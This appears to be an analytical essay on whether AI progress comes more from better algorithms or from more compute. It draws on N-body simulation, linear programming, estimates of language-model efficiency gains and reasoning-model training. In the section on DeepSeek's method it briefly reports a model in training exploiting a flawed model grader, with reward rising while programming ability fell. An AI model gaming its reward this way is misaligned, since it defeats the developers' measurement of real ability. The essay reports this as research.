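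### What the fast methods gained in practice

The table also doesn't show how long each step takes or how accurate the answer is. A step in a fast method is much more complicated than adding one pull, and grouping the bodies introduces a small error.

Measured speedups are smaller than the factor of 500,000 that counting steps would suggest for 500,000 bodies. *A Hierarchical O(N) Force Calculation Algorithm* compares a fast multipole program that was about 500 times faster than direct summation at that size with a newer method that was about 3,100 times faster, both with errors below one part in a thousand. A factor of 3,100 still equals about 23 years of hardware progress.

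Better hardware can also favour the cruder method. Yokota and Barba moved all three methods from one core of an ordinary processor to a graphics chip, which does many simple calculations at once. Direct summation became about 300 times faster, the tree method 100 times and the fast multipole method only 30 times. On the ordinary processor, both fast methods overtook direct summation at about 3,000 bodies. On the graphics chip, the tree method overtook it at about 20,000 and the fast multipole method at about 40,000. An algorithm's advantage therefore depends on the machine, so it is hard to divide the credit for progress between algorithms and hardware. The same difficulty applies to the transformer, which suits chips that work in parallel.

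For decades, astronomers hardly used the fast methods for one important N-body problem, simulating dense star clusters. Stars in these clusters pass close to one another and form tight pairs, and small errors in the calculated forces can distort the cluster's later history. Simulations of galaxies avoid much of this difficulty by weakening gravity at short range. Dehnen and Read (2011), in *N-body simulations of gravitational dynamics*, reported that the existing star-cluster programs all still used direct summation, 25 years after Barnes and Hut published their method. Star-cluster simulations had reached about a million stars, while simulations of galaxies and larger structures had passed a billion particles.

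In simulations of star clusters, the same problem that Brin cited, hardware contributed most of the speedup, which is the opposite of his result. *Dense Stellar Systems as Laboratories for Fundamental Physics* estimates that going from the 16 bodies of the first computer simulation in 1960 to a million would take 60 years and a 10¹⁵-fold increase in speed. Moore's law would supply a factor of 10¹², and better software and specially built computers would together supply the remaining factor of a thousand.

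The fast methods have since become more accurate. In *A fast multipole method for stellar dynamics*, Dehnen (2014) reduced the error to about one part in ten million with a method that was still faster than direct summation on a graphics chip above about 100,000 bodies. In *Fast Multipole Methods for N-body Simulations of Collisional Star Systems*, Mukherjee, Zhu and colleagues (2020) matched the accuracy of direct summation for clusters of more than 10,000 stars, though their program still needed to handle close encounters and paired stars better. A good algorithm can take more than 30 years to become useful for a demanding version of its problem.

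### Other problems in computing

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Martin Grötschel, a Berlin expert in optimisation. It uses a production-planning problem in linear programming, which means finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums. Solving the problem would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

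The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used this example in 2010 to support its claim that gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" gains from faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that linear programming was a single example and might not be representative.

Algorithms have also improved faster than hardware in related problems, but by smaller margins. Mixed-integer programming is like linear programming except that some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that commercial programs for it doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware, which is much faster than Moore's law. However, *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) gives similar speed-ups for the two: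 780,000 times from better methods between 1991 and 2015, and 570,000 times from hardware between 1993 and 2015. Its hardware figure implies a doubling about every 14 months, so part of the algorithms' apparent lead comes from comparing them with Moore's law.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) compared algorithms and hardware more directly, by running 20-year-old programs on modern computers and modern programs on 20-year-old computers. The programs had to decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It found that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

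Researchers tend to study problems where they know that algorithms have improved a great deal, so Sherry and Thompson set out to cover computer science more systematically. They took the problems that 57 textbooks considered important and traced each one's history through more than 1,137 research papers. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, each a set of different ways to solve one problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input, N, as when N² becomes N log N. For 110 of the families, they converted these improvements into a yearly rate and compared it with the measured progress of computer chips from 1978 to 2017.

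| Size of problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Hardware therefore improved faster than algorithms in most families at all three problem sizes. The median family improves faster than hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion. Families also varied widely around the average. Nearly half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year.

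Sherry and Thompson's analysis, like the N-body arithmetic, leaves out how much computation each step takes. For the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the full number of steps, they found that including it made almost no difference. Some methods for multiplying matrices are exceptions, because they are faster in theory but have so much fixed overhead that nobody uses them.

A more serious limit for this question is that their sample includes only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. This excludes the two fast N-body methods, which approximate the forces, and the training of language models. They suggest that algorithms have been especially important in machine learning because its datasets are so large, but they infer this from the trend in the table rather than measuring it.

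### How far the comparison applies to AI

In these problems, researchers know what a correct answer is. Newton's law fixes the force on every star, so they can check a fast method against direct summation. They can also prove how the number of steps will grow before they run the program. Nobody has an equivalent definition of a correct language model. Researchers choose a target, such as a loss or exam score, and measure how much compute different methods need to reach it. The result can change with the target, and developers keep moving to harder targets as models improve. Sherry and Thompson excluded chess ratings and weather forecasts from their comparison for much the same reason.

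The N-body methods also only save compute, since direct summation could do the same work with enough time. Some other algorithms come closer to the kind of breakthrough Hassabis means. If the number of steps doubles with each item added to a problem, 100 items take about 10³⁰ steps. An algorithm that takes N³ steps for N items would need a million. Sherry and Thompson point out that no amount of hardware improvement can transform a problem in this way. It is not known whether any of the abilities AI lacks require this kind of algorithmic change.

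Hardware improved fairly smoothly, but Sherry and Thompson found that most algorithms improved in large, infrequent jumps. In the N-body problem, two ideas published a year apart provided nearly all the reduction in how fast the work grows with the number of bodies. This looks more like Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs than like steady algorithmic progress. Mixed-integer programming improved more steadily. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes the gains there to decades of small improvements rather than to any single technique.

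Gains from better algorithms may also run out. A program that must calculate a force on each of N bodies needs at least N steps, so after 1987 there was little left to gain from making the number of steps grow more slowly with N. In Sherry and Thompson's sample, researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. The share may have fallen because some algorithms were already as good as possible, or because the easy discoveries had been made. AI could be further from its limit, but nobody knows where that limit is.

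Brin's account of Google's history is a reason not to rank algorithms too far above compute. He told the Stanford audience that after Google researchers published the transformer, the company didn't take it seriously enough or necessarily invest in scaling up the compute, and OpenAI "ran with it". Google fell behind even though it had the better algorithm first.

The largest difference is how fast compute has grown. Brin compared algorithms with Moore's law, under which chips improve by about 40% a year, but training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Even the linear programming algorithms in Grötschel's example, among the strongest evidence for Brin's view, only doubled in speed each year. Estimates of how fast language model methods have improved vary, but for Brin to be right about AI, they would have to have improved more than fivefold a year, over twice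 the annual gain in linear programming.

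## How much of language-model progress has come from algorithms?

Several groups have estimated how fast the methods behind language models improve. Their central estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year, compared with fivefold annual growth in training compute. Brin's claim holds under some of these estimates but not others. Much of the spread arises because the researchers measured different things.

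### Turning better methods into compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same score. Suppose reaching a score took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, 3 × 10²⁴ in 2024 and 10²⁴ in 2025. Better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, or nine over the two years. Researchers call that factor of nine the compute-equivalent gain.

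A developer who still used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 should get a model as good as one trained with 2023 methods and nine times as much compute. This larger amount, 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is the effective compute. It is hypothetical, since nobody trained that model with 2023 methods, and the calculation works only if newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

Such estimates count anything that reduces the compute needed, including better training text. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI review, Anson Ho therefore prefers the term "software progress" and calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

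### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, along with each model's size, training data and loss on standard collections of text. They then adapted the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with effective values that grow every year:

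N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are the yearly rates at which methods get more out of each parameter and each token. The best-fitting rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. This is about a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which later work usually rounds to three. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Ho's review gives a wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, after a recalculation with updated data.

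Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from methods. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. Together they increased effective compute by 10.3 powers of ten, of which methods contributed 4.3, or 42%.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in prediction itself came from compute and how much from algorithms. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. They attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to compute and 5 to 40% to algorithms. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only 19% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3. The team found no sign that algorithms had begun to improve more slowly, and thought their share had more likely fallen because spending on compute had accelerated.

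For the era of pretraining, the best-known study contradicts Brin. But its estimate is less certain than the precise halving time suggests. Developers adopted better methods and bought more compute at the same time, so the data can hardly separate the two effects. Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold saving between any two models. The calculation also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho, the study's joint first author, concedes in his review that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

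### What the transformer contributed

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46. By their figures, that is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years, or nearly two years' worth. Other estimates are higher. OpenAI's 2020 study of algorithmic efficiency found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

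*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the figures differ so much. The team first ran ablations: they removed or replaced one component of a model, retrained it, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested most of the well-known refinements of the past decade, such as better ways to represent word positions and adjust the model's parameters. On small models, most of these refinements cut the compute needed by less than half.

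They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward only a running summary of the earlier tokens. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4, which takes a larger model. They extrapolated that the ratio would be about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017 and much larger at those of 2023.

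| Change in method | Saving at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The total gain was 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The advantage grows with scale, as it does with the fast N-body methods. Much of what the 2024 study recorded as a steady flow of new methods may have come from a single idea that became more valuable as developers scaled it up.

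The result of Brin's comparison therefore depends on the size of the training run, and algorithms improved faster than chips only for developers who could afford large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, while chips would have improved 32-fold under Moore's law.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. A series of ever-larger models of this kind shows algorithmic progress of 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but a constant twofold advantage, with no yearly progress, when compared with an ordinary transformer from the same period. An annual rate measured against an old design is therefore a poor guide to how fast developers are improving on the current one.

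These results favour Hassabis's picture, in which one or two large ideas account for much of the progress, but they rest on a long extrapolation. Ho points out in a review that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the budgets of 2023. The two largest contributions kept their majority share when the team varied the difference between the curves by 25%. However, researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The team did no experiments with training data, and their analysis ends in 2023.

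### Newer models and harder tests

Loss on old collections of text is a poor measure of ability in programming or mathematics, and models score near the maximum on most benchmarks within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed these problems in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five researchers work there.

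To separate methods from compute, the researchers compared three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same recipe at several sizes within each generation, so the differences between sizes show the effect of extra compute. The researchers attributed the progress that compute couldn't explain to methods. Leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and about 0.3 of that would have come from methods with no growth in compute. Equivalently, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

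On this estimate, methods supplied slightly more than half of the progress, which would make Brin right. But the result depends heavily on the choice of Llama models. Llama 2 implies a fourfold yearly saving and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the researchers can't explain the difference. Their full range for the yearly saving is a factor of 1 to 50. Methods may have supplied 0.1 to 0.5 of the yearly gain of 0.55 capability units, or between a fifth and nine-tenths. The researchers also assumed that better methods save the same proportion at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this.

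Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, to its training compute, release date and developer. Ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, or about 3.5-fold a year. But at the frontier, they attributed 80 to 90% of performance to compute.

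The share of progress credited to methods depends on the study's estimate of how much compute the leading developers added. In its data, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have grown about 14-fold between the midpoints of those periods. Llama 2 was also a weak starting point, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 some months earlier. With the 14-fold figure and the same 7.5-fold gain in methods, methods would supply about 44% of the combined growth instead of 19%. The study is good evidence that methods improve several-fold a year, but much weaker evidence that compute accounts for nearly everything at the frontier.

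Progress also varies by subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given pretraining budget. On four of six benchmarks, the limits estimated from earlier models still fit later ones with an error below 2%, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. Mertens and colleagues also found a larger gain from shared methods on a mathematics test, 11-fold compared with 7.5-fold.

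They suspect that some developers have deliberately trained models for mathematics. If so, part of the measured gain comes from that focus rather than from a general improvement in how models learn. Training for a particular benchmark would exaggerate progress further, because the score would rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Ho thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, since models generalise to some extent beyond what developers train them on.

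### Catching up with a known ability

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how quickly the minimum compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025.

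The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by how informative Scher judged each score level to be gave about 60-fold. The rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which shows how much a few unusual models can affect the method. After considering other evidence, Scher's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

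Scher checked the result with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, and came out only seven and a half months later. But the newer model costs more to run, because it reasons at length before it answers and so uses many more tokens, at about the same cost per token. His figures include only training compute, which makes reasoning models look more efficient than they are overall.

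In comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed the high rates on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

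Even if Scher's figures are right, they measure progress in catching up with the best model, while Brin was talking about improving on it. Unlike the leader, a laboratory that is catching up knows that the goal is attainable, often knows roughly how someone else reached it, and can train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). If the best model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation may let others match it with 10²⁴, but it doesn't let anyone train a better model with 10²⁵.

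Mertens and colleagues credited compute with most of the gains at the frontier, but they also found that, over the same period, the smallest training run a major developer needed to reach a low fixed score shrank 50-fold. Scher presents his estimate as a measure of how quickly abilities spread, and says that progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it depends on what older methods would have done with more compute.

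### Better data and distillation

Ho's review gives a reason to doubt that algorithms, in the ordinary sense, have improved tenfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain.

Better training data may be part of the explanation. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that developers had moved from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily, and often generate, for particular tasks. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of efficiency usually leave out the compute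 that trained the teacher, so they count the smaller model's gains from it as algorithmic progress.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks to measure how much compute each improvement saved. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

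This fits poorly with Brin's ranking of new architectures and better ways of learning above scaling. A factor of 3.7 over six years is only 24% a year. Better data, like better algorithms, is distinct from compute, so it would support the broader claim that progress came from more than scale. But better data played no part in Brin's N-body example.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of that work keeps training stable, or makes it fit in the available memory, when a model is thousands of times larger than theirs, so an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP shows almost none of its benefit. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. Both effects would make methods other than data more important at the frontier than in their results.

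Millidge saw signs in 2025 that changes to the algorithms themselves were starting to contribute more. He cited reinforcement learning, new designs from DeepSeek and Google, and Muon, a new method for adjusting parameters during training. But he said reinforcement learning had become practical partly because better data had produced models good enough to learn from their own attempts.

### Why falling prices are a poor measure

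The price of using a model is an imperfect measure of algorithmic progress, but it is easier to find than training compute, which companies seldom publish. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, according to figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Much of that fall comes not from better algorithms but from cheaper chips, competition that cuts profit margins, and developers using extra compute to train small models that are cheap to run. By one estimate, each tenfold saving in running costs from this extra training takes between 10 and 100 times as much training compute.

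In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate algorithmic progress from other causes of falling prices. They found that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They measured the price of running the whole benchmark, to account for models that use more tokens. When they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for falling hardware prices, the remaining fall was about 3-fold a year. Over the same period, the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

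This threefold rate is almost the same as the baseline for training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the match as agreement between two kinds of measurement and pools them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls it a coincidence, because one figure concerns training and the other concerns running a finished model, where distillation explains most of the gain. The second reading seems more convincing, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, so there is no particular reason to expect the two rates to match.

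### Brin's claim as a sum

Gains from compute and from methods multiply, so we need logarithms to divide the credit between them. If methods improve threefold in a year and compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10 and that of 5 is 1.61, so methods supply 1.10 out of 2.71, or 41%. In general:

methods' share = log(a) / (log(a) + log(c))

Here a is the yearly improvement in methods and c is the yearly growth in compute. The table uses fivefold growth for c, a figure the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives for the largest models.

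| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models, recipes and data together | 1.57-fold | 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 32% |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 41% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, leading models | 6-fold | 53% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess for all training | 10-fold | 59% |
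| MIRI, catching up | 16-fold to 60-fold | 63 to 72% |

Brin would be right if algorithms improved more than fivefold a year, and the estimates most relevant to leading models fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho's guess of tenfold would support Brin, but its 80% range runs from 2-fold to 50-fold, which puts algorithms' share of progress anywhere from 30 to 71%. Brin's guess is therefore reasonable, but the measurements don't establish it. They also miss much of what has happened since 2024, because developers publish too little about their post-training for anyone to estimate how fast it has improved.

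The sum also assumes that the two factors are independent, so that a better method multiplies the effect of compute by the same amount at every scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes this assumption when it multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and better algorithms to get tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Experiments give reasons to doubt it. In Patel and Han's results, savings of 12-fold and 3.7-fold should combine to 44-fold, but the best recipe and the best data together saved only about 15-fold. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate improvements to their small model and expected a 21.7-fold total, but measured 7.9-fold.

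When the gains from a new design depend on scale, credit can't be divided cleanly between the design and scaling. Suppose a design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 for a small model and by a factor of 100 for one that takes a thousand times as much compute. A developer who adopts the design and scales up a thousandfold gains a factor of 100,000, or five powers of ten. If the developer changes the design first, the design supplies one of the five powers and scaling supplies four. If scaling comes first, the design supplies two. The design's share is therefore 20% or 40%, depending only on the order. Shapley values average the two to get 30%, which is a convention for splitting a gain that needed both.

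The same dependence complicates Brin's forecast that algorithms will matter more. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the supply of new chips does now, and methods kept improving threefold, methods' share of progress would rise from 41% to 55%. Brin would then be right, although AI would be improving more slowly. But if most of the gain from methods comes from using a few ideas at ever-larger scale, slower growth in compute would reduce that gain too, until someone found another idea as good as the transformer.

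## Was the step to reasoning models a breakthrough or more scaling?

The best candidate for a breakthrough since 2023 is the reasoning model. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. If breakthroughs and scaling are separate routes to AGI, we should be able to say which one produced reasoning models.

### How DeepSeek trained a reasoning model

OpenAI gave few details of how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with a base model, which has only been through pretraining. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. It gave the model no human examples of reasoning at this stage, and called the result R1-Zero.

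In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was right, and another if it followed the required format. Nothing graded the reasoning itself. Training then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive weight makes attempts like this one more likely in future, and a negative weight makes them less likely. Ignoring format, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its weight is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, so the questions have to be hard for the model but not impossible.

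R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not told it to check its work. Presumably attempts that included checking were right more often, so training made checking more common.

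This took about 101,000 hours of chip time, which DeepSeek valued at $202,000. It was only 3.75% of the pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The Chinchilla formula predicts that 3.75% more pretraining compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss by about 0.001.

The method depends on a reliable grader. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used a second model to grade the answers, and the model in training learned to exploit the grader's flaws. In one experiment, the model's reward kept rising while it got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used such graders only briefly. It regards scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable grader as an unsolved problem.

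### Longer answers and parallel answers

After training a reasoning model, a developer can improve its answers further by using more inference compute, for example by letting the model write more. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers to 65,536 tokens late in training, the answers became longer and the model's accuracy jumped.

Another way is to run several attempts in parallel. DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME question 16 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 77.9% to 86.7% using 16 times the inference compute. Voting works when correct attempts agree and mistakes vary, but if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the right answer, extra attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

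Checking a model's attempts can find a correct answer that voting would miss. A model that solves a problem on 10% of its attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16, and the checking in Deep Think is meant to pick out the right attempt. In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, Hassabis said Google was experimenting with large swarms of agents and with smaller groups that think in several directions and combine their results. He expected such uses to take up whatever inference compute was available.

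### What thinking added in board games

In May 2025, Hassabis and Brin both tried to quantify the value of thinking, using DeepMind's game-playing programs. These programs combine a neural network, which suggests moves, with a search through the positions that might follow. Hassabis said they played at perhaps master level with the search turned off and "way beyond world champion level" with it on. He put the difference at "600 Elo plus", according to The Singju Post's transcript. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a player rated 600 points higher should score about 97% of the available points.

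The measured gap in Go was much larger. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 program, at about 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, a difference of 2,130 points. The best human player, Ke Jie, had a rating of about 3,700, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). If the two scales are comparable, the program was about 650 points below him without search and almost 1,500 above him with it. Hassabis's description was therefore about right, but his number was far too low for this program. Even 2,130 may understate the value of search, because AlphaGo Zero also used search during training to give its network better moves to learn from.

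Brin recalled that matching the effect of search would have taken 5,000 times as much training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports the closest published test, which trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points and could replace about 15 times the search compute. At that rate, the largest search in the test, 512 times the smallest, was equivalent to about 200 times the training. A search would have to be about 22,000 times the smallest to be equivalent to 5,000 times the training.

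Brin's figure is thus possible for a program that searches far more than Jones's models did, though Jones didn't test that much search. It also fits AlphaGo Zero better than Hassabis's does. If each tenfold increase in training also added 500 Elo points in Go, 5,000 times the training would add about 1,850 points, and a gain of 600 points would take only 16 times the training. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but these games are also much simpler than Go.

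The games show that thinking can replace a great deal of training, but we can't infer from them how much it replaces in a language model. A Go program knows the rules exactly, so it never misjudges which position a move leads to. Hassabis pointed out that a model reasoning about the real world has no such guarantee, and that its errors can compound over a long plan. He still thought the gains from thinking might be even bigger in the real world, because it is so much more complicated.

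Thinking and training also differ in how many problems they help with. Jones explains that search has to improve the answer to only one problem, while training has to improve the answers to all of them. Search is therefore cheap for a single hard question, but the developer has to pay for it again with every question, so training more may be cheaper for a model with millions of users.

### How well reinforcement learning scales

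Pretraining had scaling laws by 2020, but reinforcement learning for language models had nothing comparable until much later. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to look for one. They measured how often a model solved mathematics problems that they had kept out of its training, and fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

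R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is that share at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling R approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. With B at 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model makes 80% of its eventual gain by twice C_mid and 94% by four times C_mid. After that, more compute adds very little unless something else changes.

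The team fitted the curve to the first half of a run that used 100,000 hours of chip time, and it closely predicted the second half. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the curve's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and letting the model reason at greater length also raised it. A larger model overtook a smaller one while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The team's best recipe used only techniques that others had already published.

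The ceiling may limit performance less in practice than the curve implies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that performance usually levels off only at amounts of compute that most researchers can't afford. Below those amounts, a simpler law fits about as well, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Predictions from either law were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but less so for programming and planning. That range is too short to show where the leading models will level off.

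Companies have increased this kind of training very quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Such growth can't last, which is one reason Toby Ord expects a slowdown. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, so it could grow about 27-fold before the two were equal. Another tenfold increase would then make the whole training run use more than five times as much compute.

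Ord also criticises reinforcement learning as a very inefficient use of compute. In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer to learn from at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then get only a right-or-wrong grade on its final answer, which is at most one bit of information. All the grades R1-Zero received would fit in less than a megabyte.

R1-Zero's low cost suggests that this inefficiency mattered little at first, because a small amount of feedback was enough to improve a capable base model. It matters more as tasks get longer, since each grade takes more compute and time. DeepSeek had already run into this problem with software engineering. It did little reinforcement learning on those tasks because the answers took so long to evaluate, and R1 was not much better at them than the company's earlier model.

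### New abilities or better use of old ones

If so little feedback can improve a model so much, the model may already have had the ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. They compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

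The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score on 256 attempts fell.

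To see how both can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average success rate per attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but it can now solve only one of them.

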